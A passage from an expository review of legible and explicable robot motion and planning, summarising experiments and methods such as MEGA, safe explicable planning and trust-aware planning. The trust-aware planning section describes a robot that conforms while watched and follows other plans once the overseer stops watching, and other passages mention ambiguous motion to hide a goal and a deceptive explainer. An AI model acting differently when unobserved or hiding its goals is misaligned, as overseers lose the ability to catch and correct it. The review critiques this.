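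| Halfway point | Length of the whole path | Probability of the ward, doors only | Probability of the ward, "neither" included |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 4.12 m | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.56 m | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| (3, 2) | 6.43 m | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| (10, 2) | 19.42 m | 0.88 | Below 0.01 |

In the last column, moderate exaggeration helps but strong exaggeration does harm. The turning point depends on the weight, and 0.05 is only an illustrative value.

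Dragan and Srinivasa expected the same rise and fall in real observers, but chose a simpler remedy, a cap on the total cost of the path. While the path's cost is below the cap, the optimiser works as before. Once the cost reaches the cap, the optimiser removes the part of each step that would raise it further, so it can only reshape the path. They call the permitted range a "trust region" because they trust their model of the observer only within it. They acknowledge that the cap keeps the robot away from cases where the model fails but does not correct the model.

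### What people inferred in the experiments

For their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot moving towards one of two objects that stood close together, or of a two-armed robot named HERB or a human reaching for one. The dot, the robot and the human each had one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. The researchers slowed the videos down, gave HERB's elbow and fingers the same motion in both versions, and cropped out the human's head so that their gaze would not reveal the goal.

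Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. On average, the predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the difference held for the dot and the human but not for HERB. However, they print a p-value of 0.28 for the human, which doesn't support that claim unless it is a misprint.

The other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones (p = 0.019), while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity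 makes them hesitate.

Both effects were small. In each part of the experiment, the choice of path accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in people's scores. The results support the claim that a robot sometimes has to give up some predictability to become more legible, but a designer could not count on a particular observer noticing the difference.

The second experiment tested the cap, using a dot and two goals. It produced 297 usable responses from 320 recruits. Each person saw either the most efficient path or one of six that the optimiser had made under caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The path now accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most efficient one. The average score was highest at a cap of 40, although the larger caps allowed much more exaggeration.

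It also didn't fall significantly, although Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted it would. When they looked at individual answers, they found that people who saw the most exaggerated path tended to answer either almost at once or only at the end. The score was based on when people chose to stop the video, so it could not show whether the middle of the path had confused them.

They therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people watched the first half of a path, then named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, with wrong answers counting against it, was higher for the cap of 40 than for the most efficient path or the cap of 320. (The printed p-value for the comparison between 40 and 320 is 0.45, but the reported t-statistic of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.) People who saw the path with the cap of 320 were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal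 (p < 0.001).

This is good evidence that exaggeration stops helping at some point and eventually makes people doubt what they are seeing. A designer can't use it to find that point for another robot. The number 40 is specific to one scene and one way of measuring cost, and the participants watched a dot move across a screen for 28 seconds with nothing else to do. Dragan and Srinivasa list the choice of the cap among the open problems and suggest learning it from each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

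### Five people and five expectations

HERB's predictable path went straight to the object, but many participants had drawn something closer to the legible path, which curved in from the right. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training how they expected HERB to move. Each imagined a different motion and gave a different reason for it.

Two of them expected HERB to come in from the right because of the other object. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock the object over, and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected a stiff movement in two straight segments, one joint at a time. A fourth thought HERB would grasp the bottle from above because that would suit its hand better. The fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

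These are sensible guesses about what an unfamiliar machine can do, and each would need its own cost function. A model of the average observer could merge them into an expectation that none of the five people held, much as the majority answers about self-driving cars may not have matched any one driver's views. HERB was only picking up a bottle, and people's expectations will probably differ even more when an agent's abilities are further from everyday experience, because they have less to base their guesses on.

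Even so, HERB's legible path helped people identify its goal. Inferring a goal may require less agreement among observers than predicting a path. People with quite different ideas about HERB's arm could still agree that a hand moving away from one object was probably going to the other. If so, a method that assumes a single observer's model is safer for showing which of two goals the agent is pursuing than for matching people's detailed expectations.

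That advantage can disappear if the robot's list of goals omits one that the supervisor considers possible. Suppose the hall has a third door, to the pharmacy, at (3, 4). The supervisor considers it as likely as the other two, but the designer has left it out of the robot's calculation. At the halfway point of the direct path, the supervisor gives the ward a probability of 0.41. If the robot swings out through (1.5, 2) instead, the supervisor's probability for the ward falls to 0.35, and the pharmacy's is 0.54. In the robot's calculation, the swing raises the ward's probability to 0.76.

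An overseer may well worry most about a goal that the designer never thought to list. Sometimes a destination is also the wrong thing to show. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) found that people in a hallway walked more smoothly when a robot showed which side it would pass on than when it showed where it was going. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot has no goal of its own. It helps a person who is steering it, and its motion is meant to show its estimate of that person's goal.

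Dragan's thesis considers two ways to handle differences between observers. A robot can learn a cost function from movements a particular observer demonstrates, or it can let the observer watch until its way of moving becomes familiar. In the 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa report that familiarity helped when the robot moved in a fairly natural way but had severe limits, especially for less natural motion.

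### Learning the observer from data

*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) replaces the hand-written cost function with a neural network. The network estimates how strongly passing through each point on a path suggests each goal. The method adds up each goal's estimates along the path and converts the total into a probability. The network measures positions relative to the goal and considers one goal at a time, so it also works in scenes with new layouts or more goals.

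The researchers trained the network on 100,000 simulated paths of a robot arm, with labels from four existing hand-written models of the observer, including Dragan and Srinivasa's. In tests on new paths, some in new scenes, its output matched that of the model it was imitating between 88 and 100 percent of the time. It could therefore stand in for any of the four, but it had learned nothing about people beyond what the models' designers had assumed.

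The network needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80 percent accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues concede is too many for people to label by hand. A rival method needed ten times as many. A designer could perhaps collect 10,000 labels from a crowd, but the network would then model the crowd, while the HERB interviews suggest that a robot would have to know about the individual.

### Legible motion from diffusion models

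Other researchers have stopped modelling the observer's expectations altogether. Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), train a robot on demonstrations in which people steer it to its goals in various ways, some direct and some with a wide swing. They use a diffusion model, which generates a movement by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the model estimates the noise three times: once for the true goal, once for the opposing goal and once without any goal. The method combines the estimates as

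(1 + w) × estimate for true goal − αw × estimate for opposing goal − (1 − α)w × estimate without a goal

The weight w sets how strongly the method steers towards movements typical of the true goal alone, and α divides the subtraction between the other two estimates. Bronars and colleagues make w largest at the start of a movement and then let it decay, which they found critical for keeping the robot's success rate high. This also helps the observer, because early signs of the goal are the most useful.

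A designer may not always want the most legible movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a legibility setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion, which could be used to hide a goal, through 0 for predictable motion to 1 for the most legible. One diffusion model draws a path with the requested legibility, and a second turns it into robot actions. At the most legible setting, the method roughly matched *Legibility Diffuser* on two numerical scores, and the robot reached its target every time. Shi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and did not report how much longer the legible paths were.

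Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of efficiency in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. Their robot exaggerates its motion only when another goal lies inside an ellipse drawn around the route to the true one. In that case, a small added network steers the diffusion model towards legible motion. Otherwise, a second network steers it towards efficient motion. The table gives their results for an arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how far the arm stays from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. On both scales, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data.

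| Method | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with no steering | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Bronars and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The method that always exaggerates gives the best separation in ambiguous scenes but is much less efficient, even in clear scenes where nobody would doubt the goal. Switching avoids this loss of efficiency in clear scenes and reduces it in ambiguous ones. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild the competing method themselves, so its figures depend partly on their settings. In a similar test with a wheeled robot, the rebuilt method's efficiency in clear scenes averaged −0.07, meaning its typical path was longer than the longest one in the training data. Steering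 a diffusion model away from the wrong goal can evidently push its paths outside the range of its training data.

None of these three papers tested what people inferred from the motion, so although the newer methods are better at generating motion, they give no better evidence that people understand it. Their scores reward distance from the wrong goal, and only Jacquet Crétides and colleagues weigh this against path length. The scores don't fall if an observer starts to think that the robot is going to neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments in 2013 had already shown why this matters.

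### Legible plans for whole tasks

A robot that can't swing its arm can still reveal its goal by what it does first. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, the researchers extend the idea from movements to sequences of actions. Their observer judges each goal by the ratio

R = cost of the cheapest plan for the goal / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far

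R is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan for the goal, and lower if they would be wasteful. The probability of the observed actions, given the goal, is proportional to e^(R/τ), where a smaller τ means the observer draws firmer conclusions. An ordinary planning program can find both costs. To find the second, the researchers change the problem description so that every solution contains the observed actions in the right order.

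Like explicability, legibility can rise or fall as a plan grows, so the researchers ask an existing program for up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. They calculate how close the observer would be to certainty about the true goal after each step of each plan, take the average and pick the plan with the highest value of

average legibility − γ × cost of the plan

The penalty γ serves a similar purpose to the cap on motion. The researchers tested the method on ten problems from each of nine standard planning domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows results for five of the domains when the observer sees every action. Each figure is a multiple of the value for the lowest-cost plan.

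| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Cost, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, legible plans in some domains were three to six times as long as the lowest-cost ones. In those domains, the planner could raise its score by repeating loops of actions, just as the motion optimiser kept pushing its path outward. A small penalty removed most of the extra cost in the logistics problems and kept a worthwhile gain in legibility. In the grid problems, plan cost rose by 22 percent for almost no gain, and in intrusion detection no alternative plan was more legible. With γ at 0.1, the average gain over all nine domains shrank to about 1 percent.

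The researchers also simulated observers who miss some events, by randomly deleting up to 80 percent of the actions and their details. Without a penalty, the gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while in intrusion detection it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. They conclude that legibility is hard to predict in a new task. Yammanuru and colleagues address the same problem for moving robots watched by several observers, each of whom sees only part of the route. Their planner scores a path separately for each observer, using only the part that observer can see.

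All the observers in the planning tests were simulated. The researchers' own example shows what a robot might give up to be legible. A rescue robot searches a building while its commander watches on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot told the commander in words where it was going at the start of the mission. To make its destination clear from its movement as well, it steers away from the other rooms and drives over obstacles the commander can't see, instead of taking the best route.

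## Changing the plan or explaining it, and what each costs

A robot can change its route to suit an observer, which adds moves to every trip, or it can keep its best route and explain it, which requires the observer to listen. Planning researchers have built methods for both approaches and for mixtures of the two, and have measured the extra effort involved in a few small studies.

### Telling the observer what is missing

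In model reconciliation, the agent starts from its best plan and looks for facts to tell the observer. Each fact corrects one item in the observer's model, such as whether a path is clear or what an action requires. The explanation is complete if it satisfies this condition:

cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

An observer who has heard the facts and reasons correctly will then find no cheaper plan than the one the agent chose.

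The agent could meet this condition by reporting every difference between the two models, but Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that this may overwhelm the observer with irrelevant detail. They prefer a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of facts that meets the condition.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rescue robot that has to get from point P1 to point P17 in a damaged building. Its commander, working from an outdated map, expects it to go through P16. But the passage from P16 to P17 is blocked, and the passage from P2 to P3, which the commander believes is on fire, is clear. The robot's best route runs through P2 and P3. The minimally complete explanation consists of those two facts about the passages.

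Neither fact is enough alone. If the commander hears only that P2 to P3 is clear, the route by P16 still looks better. If the commander hears only that P16 to P17 is blocked, a third route, where the robot has to clear some rubble, seems the sensible one.

The commander also wrongly thinks that a door at P8 is locked. The explanation leaves this out because the route through the door is longer than the robot's route, so the correction would change nothing. A short explanation can therefore leave the observer with false beliefs that can cause trouble later.

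Suppose the hospital supervisor has heard about the crates and accepts the loop round the building. The supervisor also believes the courtyard gate is locked, when in fact it is open but the courtyard is flooded. The next day, to explain a different errand, the robot mentions that the gate is open. The supervisor now thinks there was a short cut through the courtyard, and yesterday's loop looks wasteful again. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a stricter kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the agent explains afterwards, but the agent has to explain more at the start.

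The definition has a more serious limit, because model reconciliation assumes that the observer can work out the best plan once the facts are right. The supervisor might know every distance in the hospital and still not see why the robot visits twelve wards in such an odd order. The two models then match, so the minimally complete explanation contains no facts. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that complex cases will also need other help, such as a simplified version of the problem or a demonstration of why a particular alternative fails.

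People who explain plans seem to notice this gap. Chakraborti and colleagues asked 22 people to justify a robot's route by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as they could, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many of those without a limit added written comments, and some participants compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

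### Searching for a mixture

An agent doesn't have to choose between explaining everything and conforming completely. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe an algorithm called MEGA that looks for the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

number of facts in the explanation + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the agent's best plan)

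The plan also has to be optimal in the observer's corrected model. The designer sets α, the number of facts that one unit of extra plan cost is worth. In the hospital, moving the crates and driving down the corridor has a plan cost 8 higher than the loop but needs no explanation, so its total is 8α. If the robot takes the loop, it has to mention the crates, which is one fact, so the total is 1. The robot should take the loop and explain when α is above 1/8, and move the crates when it is below.

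MEGA searches through possible versions of the observer's model, starting with the current one and an empty explanation. At each step it makes one more correction, finds the lowest-cost plan in the resulting model, and calculates the total above. It keeps the best result so far and stops when it reaches a model whose lowest-cost plan is also a best plan for the agent. Because it tries shorter explanations first, no longer explanation could improve the total after that point. Each correction brings the observer's model closer to the agent's, so the agent never tells the observer anything it has reason to think false. A deceptive agent could drop this restriction.

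When α is zero, the agent picks the plan that needs the shortest explanation. When α is high enough, it picks whichever of its best plans needs the shortest explanation. An α equal to the total number of differences between the models is high enough, provided that every worse plan costs at least one unit more than the best ones.

The researchers tried this on a real robot in a mock rescue. The commander expected the robot to follow a passage that was impassable. At low α, the robot cleared rubble from another passage and reported one fact, that the expected passage was blocked. At high α, it went through gaps left by collapsed walls, so it didn't have to clear rubble, but it had to report three facts to explain its route. Even with the most explicable plan, the robot had to report one fact, because it couldn't carry out the plan the commander expected.

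Another of their examples is a Mars rover that has had a software update. An onlooker who knows only the old version thinks the rover must collect and report soil and rock samples before it can take a picture. Once the rover is in position, taking the picture requires one action, but the onlooker expects a plan with six. The rover can follow the old plan or explain as many as six changes to an impatient onlooker.

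The search is slow because every version of the observer's model is a new planning problem, and ten differences allow 1,024 versions. Chakraborti and colleagues timed it on six problems with 2, 7 and 10 differences. With two differences, no run took longer than 46 seconds. Three of the 18 runs took over an hour, and the slowest took 5,576 seconds, or about 93 minutes, which is longer than a rescue commander could wait. The search is also incomplete, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, because it checks only one lowest-cost plan for each model and so can miss a lower-cost mixture.

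Their alternative treats telling the observer a fact as an action with its own cost. The planner keeps two records of the situation, one of what is true and one of what the observer believes. A physical action can change both, so an observer who sees the robot open a door learns, without being told, that it was unlocked. On five standard planning domains, this method solved 39 of 75 problems within the time limit, while a simplified form of the MEGA search solved 22.

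On the map with the door at P8, the choice of plan depends on the cost of a message. An ordinary move costs 10. The robot's best route costs 80 and needs two messages. The route through the door costs 100 but needs only one message, that P16 to P17 is blocked, because the commander will see the door open. When a message costs 1, the best route has the lower total, 82 against 101. When a message costs 100, the door route has the lower total, 200 against 280. The totals are equal when a message costs 20, the same as two ordinary moves.

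### What the rescue study measured

Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play the commander in an online version of the rescue task. Each person saw 12 maps, each with a plan for the robot drawn on it, and had to decide whether that plan was the best one. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. On half the maps, the plan was the robot's best. On the others, it could be an explicable plan or a "balanced" plan between the explicable plan and the best one.

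| Plan shown | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts in the explanation | Cost relative to the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Explicable plan | 16 | 0 | 2.9 |

The price of explicability was thus about 2.9. Putting the averages into MEGA's formula gives totals of 2.5 for the best plan, 1 + 3α for the balanced plan and 10.5α for the explicable plan. The explicable plan has the lowest total only if α is below about 0.13, and the best plan only if α is above 0.5. Going from the best plan to the balanced one saves explaining 1.5 facts and adds 3 units to the plan's cost, or 2 units per fact. Going from the balanced plan to the explicable one saves explaining one more fact but adds another 7.5 units, which is worthwhile only if the designer puts a very high value on not having to explain that fact.

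These figures are only a rough guide. The averages come from 124 cases of the best plan, 25 of the balanced plan and 40 of the explicable plan, and the three sets did not cover the same problems, so some of the difference in plan cost may come from harder maps. The thresholds also assign every fact the same communication cost and leave out the effort of understanding it, as the researchers acknowledge.

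The commanders' behaviour gives a further reason to doubt the middle option. They asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as for the robot's best plans, because both looked wasteful on the commander's map. Balanced plans cost the robot about 50% more than its best plans, and the only benefit was a shorter explanation.

Explicable plans drew fewer requests, but people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though the plan was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. The scoring could certainly account for a lot. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one and an explanation took away 5 points, so asking made sense for anyone who thought it would raise their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.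 But a commander who could see at a glance that the route was the shortest would have had no reason to ask, so observers evidently don't always recognize when a plan is optimal in their own model.

(The exact shares are uncertain. The researchers report 382 cases that required explanations, while 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324 maps, so the count may include repeats.)

In their separate account of the same study, Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation then overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. Most also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. This is good evidence that people can use corrections to a map. But the robot could carry out every plan in the study, although the researchers had warned participants of a 400-point penalty for accepting one it couldn't. The results therefore show that explanations help people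 accept sound plans, but not whether they help people reject unsound ones.

### Why the price has no ceiling

The figure of 2.9 from one set of maps is little guide to how much a plan's cost will rise on another task. The self-driving car's explicable plans had the same cost as its lowest-cost plans on six of 13 problems, while some of the legible plans in the 2026 planning tests had more than six times the minimum cost when nothing penalised length. A small change to the hospital example shows that there is no general limit on the increase.

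The supervisor expects the robot to take the corridor, at a cost of 10. The loop costs 16. Let K be the cost of clearing whatever is in the corridor. The price of explicability is then

(10 + K) / 16

With the crates, K is 14 and the price is 1.5. If the obstacle is a row of full filing cabinets and K is 150, the price is 10. If builders have bricked up the corridor, the robot has no explicable plan. The supervisor's model is the same in all three cases, so the supervisor can't use it to work out the price of demanding an expected route, which depends entirely on facts the supervisor doesn't have.

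A single sentence about the corridor would solve the problem every time, but other explanations can be much longer. Suppose the hospital has forty routes that look shorter than the loop on the supervisor's floor plan, and each has a separate obstruction. The supervisor won't accept the loop as the best route until the robot has reported all forty obstructions. An agent that knows much more than its overseer may have trouble both with changing its plan and with explaining it.

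An agent that can either change its plan or explain it is better off than one that can only change it. Under MEGA's formula, the agent never accepts more extra plan cost than the length of the full explanation divided by α, because beyond that point explaining gives a lower total. With one fact to tell and α at 0.1, the hospital robot would accept at most 10 extra units of cost. This limit no longer applies when the robot cannot send a message or the overseer has no time to read one.

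### Setting a limit in advance

A weight such as α also makes it hard for a designer to see how bad a plan they have allowed. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, object that cost and explicability have different scales, so a weight that looks reasonable may let the agent accept a very bad plan to look normal. In their example, a robot has to hand someone a box, and the person expects it at the nearer of two spots, next to a cup. If the cup is empty, the robot can do what the person expects. If it's full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, and the person may not have noticed that it's full.

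Their method replaces the weight with a limit. The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest return in the observer's model, subject to

return in the agent's model ≥ δ × highest possible return in the agent's model

The return is the total reward the agent can expect, and δ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the designer chooses. The condition has to hold from every situation, including those partway through a task, so a good start can't make up for a terrible position later.

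In one test world, the agent can walk along a cliff edge without slipping, but the observer thinks it might fall and expects it to stay well back. The return is 94 along the edge and 90 for the longest safe detour. Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ at 90/94, or about 0.957, which permits the detour and rules out anything much worse.

A limit on lost return is different from a limit on the price of explicability. If reaching the goal earned 100 and each step cost 1, a 6-step path would return 94 and a 10-step path would return 90. The second path would be 67 percent longer, but its return would be only about 4 percent lower. A designer who cares about time or fuel would do better to cap the cost directly. In the hospital, for example, a cap of 1.25 would allow routes that cost up to 20 and keep the robot away from the crates.

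Because the condition applies from every situation, several behaviours can satisfy it without any of them being best everywhere. The exact search finds them all, but in a 20-cell cliff world with δ at 0.85, it examined about 274,000 of the more than four billion complete behaviours. A greedy search, which keeps making changes that suit the observer within the limit, needed to examine only 19 to find one acceptable behaviour.

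The limit protects people only from dangers that the agent's model penalises. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low return in that model, but if the reward leaves out the risk of a shock, the agent's calculations show no harm in using the spot beside the cup. The limit can also make things worse when the observer is right and the agent is wrong. The delivery robot that stacked drinks on electronic devices improved when it deferred to people's expectations, but a strict limit on extra cost would have stopped it from making the separate trips.

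### Changing the building instead of the route

When a robot does the same job every day, a permanent change to its surroundings may be more efficient than a detour or a message each time. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter that can't fit between two tables. Customers don't know this and wonder why it always goes the long way round. The owner could put up two barriers. The robot would take the same route, but customers would see that the gap is closed and expect the detour.

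The barriers serve the same purpose as an explanation but don't have to be repeated. Whether they are worth putting up depends on how often the robot will surprise people. Kulkarni and colleagues use a weighted sum of the cost of the changes, the cost of the robot's plans and a score for surprise. In their restaurant simulation, barriers were not worth putting up if each customer saw the robot once, but they were worth it if each customer saw the robot up to ten times.

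They also assume that surprise wears off. If people have a 10 percent chance of ceasing to care with each repetition, the total surprise over T repetitions is

first surprise × (1 − 0.9^T) / 0.1

The total surprise is 6.5 times the first surprise after ten repetitions and can never exceed 10 times. Any extra work for the robot counts in full each time, so over 50 repetitions it can outweigh the surprise that the changes prevent. In a parcel-delivery test where the changes forced the robot to take extra steps, the method recommended changes when the task would be repeated over a short period, but none when it would be repeated 50 times.

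That assumption is reasonable for restaurant customers, whose surprise is only a nuisance, but less reasonable for an overseer. Someone who has watched a robot do something strange fifty times may have stopped noticing it without ever learning whether there was a good reason for it.

The researchers tested the method on simulated problems from three planning domains, with 20 sets of problems in each.

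| Domain | Repetitions | Fall in surprise score | Rise in plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 1 or 10 | 85% | 10% |
| Moving on a grid | 1 or 10 | 59% | 0% |
| Delivering parcels | 1 | 29% | 8% |
| Delivering parcels | 10 | 39% | 15% |

The falls look large partly because the score grows exponentially with the number of surplus actions the observer sees, so removing just one cuts it by 63 percent. The main drawback is the rise in plan cost. In the block and parcel domains, the changes were new rules the robot had to obey, such as making the driver get out before loading. On the grid, the changes only corrected the imagined observer's belief that the robot could move diagonally, so they did not raise its plan cost. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a robot locked in a cage would be perfectly explicable but would never get anything done.

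### Conforming until the overseer trusts the robot

An overseer who trusts a robot may stop watching it, and the robot then doesn't need to act as the overseer expects. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea by dividing the overseer's trust into levels and having the robot choose, for each level, whether to follow its explicable plan or its best one.

The robot's choice of plan affects the cost of the current task and how much the overseer trusts it in the next. If the robot follows an explicable plan, trust rises by one level. If it follows a surprising plan while the overseer isn't watching, trust also rises, because the overseer sees only the finished job. If the overseer is watching, a surprising plan can lower trust, and the overseer may stop the robot before it reaches its goal. The robot minimises its expected cost over a long series of tasks,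 with later costs counting for less.

In a rover example with four levels, the chance that the overseer is watching falls from 100 percent at the lowest level to 24 percent at the highest. The method has the rover follow the explicable plan at the first three levels and its best plan at the fourth. Starting from the lowest level, the expected cost was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always follows the explicable plan. Most of the reduction comes from work the rover does unobserved.

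Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could either watch the robot or earn 100 points by labelling images. If the robot failed while the participant was labelling, the participant lost 200 points. Some participants had a robot that adapted to their trust, and others had one that always conformed, always followed its best plan, or chose at random.

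The average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156 with the adaptive robot and 3,170 with the robot that always conformed. In the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the adaptive robot and 0.39 with the one that always followed its best plan. Trust grew somewhat faster with the robot that always conformed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

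The twentyfold difference in cost mostly reflects the test's design. The researchers set the cost of removing or crossing rubble at values from 4 to 245, and other values could have made the ratio 2 or 200. They also excluded everyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer. Judging by the reported statistics, the comparison between the adaptive and the always-conforming robot used only 28 of the 42 people in those groups. The result supports the narrower claim that a robot can behave oddly some of the time without losing most people's trust if it begins by doing what they expect.

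The overseer's trust rests on the wrong evidence, because it comes from watching plans that the robot picked to look normal. The overseer then relaxes just as the robot switches to plans of another kind. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, which would make the unwatched plans better. They recognise that it may not be, and suggest giving the robot some doubt about its model and a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, so that it doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. The size of that penalty would depend on how often the robot's model is wrong, which is hard for an overseer to discover after they stop watching.

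## Whether people work and supervise better with legible robots

A robot that takes a wider path to make its goal clear spends more time on every trip. Someone working beside it may make up that time by starting their own part of the job sooner. For a supervisor, the detour is worthwhile only if it helps them notice a wrong destination early enough to stop the robot. Researchers have mostly studied people who work alongside a robot, and a robot that is easy to work with may still make errors that are hard to catch.

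### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes a mock tea shop in which 18 people each worked with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. To start early, the person had to work out from the arm's movement which cup it was reaching for. Everyone knew that the robot would take the two front cups first, then the two back cups, so only the first and third orders required a guess. The front cups stood far apart, but the back cups were closer together and further from the robot. This made the third order ambiguous, and the researchers used it as the test.

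Each person did a round with each of three kinds of motion. Predictable motion was the most efficient reach, and legible motion came from Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser. "Functional" motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and it came from a planner that searches at random and often produces odd twists. The researchers generated a few functional paths and picked the least legible one, to include the accidental deception that such planners sometimes cause. The study therefore probably exaggerates how bad functional motion usually is.

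People identified the cup 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. Legible motion made no difference on the first order, because the efficient reach already made the goal clear.

Most of the time saved was lost by the end of the job. The total time, from the robot's first movement to the last ingredient reaching the tray, did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people guessed right early but then hesitated while collecting ingredients and looked back at the robot. Fifteen of the 18 still finished sooner with legible motion, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so legible motion probably does save a little time overall that the reported test did not detect.

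The researchers also made every reach take the same amount of time, so the legible arm moved faster to cover its longer path. The study therefore did not measure the extra time a longer path would take a robot already moving as fast as it safely can.

Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall. Ratings of fluency, trust and comfort were significantly higher for legible and predictable motion than for functional motion, but did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Several people saw a purpose in the functional motion, although a random search had produced it. One said the robot had "tricked me", and another thought it was searching before it chose a cup.

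### Why people said they had expected it

The questionnaire also asked how well each reach matched what people would have expected, given the cup. People tended to rate the legible reach higher, even though predictable motion should have had a clear advantage and the robot had already used it in the practice round. Their ratings for "expected" and "made its goal clear" were very strongly correlated (r = 0.91). Some described the legible reach as direct or efficient, and some wrongly remembered the predictable reach as starting towards the wrong cup.

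Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that people who found a motion easy to work with concluded afterwards that they had expected it. To test the idea, they gave 16 people online the same scene without a job to do. These people imagined the reach they expected, watched videos of both, and chose the closer match. About 70 percent of the choices went to the predictable reach (p = 0.025). That p-value is what 22 out of 32 choices would give, so each person apparently chose twice. The follow-up removed the task but also replaced a real robot with a video, so the task may not be the whole explanation, though it is the most plausible one.

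Any study that asks people afterwards whether they understood a robot may get misleading answers. In the tea shop study, the questionnaire result on expectation was in the wrong direction. The questionnaire also found no significant difference between legible and predictable motion in how clear the robot's goal had been, although people had identified the goal in a third less time with legible motion. Someone who approves an agent's plan and then sees the job go well may similarly say they followed the plan all along. It is safer to ask people what they expect before the robot moves, or to stop it partway and ask them what it will do next.

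### Passing a robot in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues found a similar gap between what people reported and how they moved. In their first experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a slow robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. The table gives the time to spare, which is how long before their closest point in each encounter the person and the robot were on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart.

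| What the robot's motion showed | Time to spare | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side both were drifting towards | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, avoiding the one the person seemed likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, picked at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
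| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

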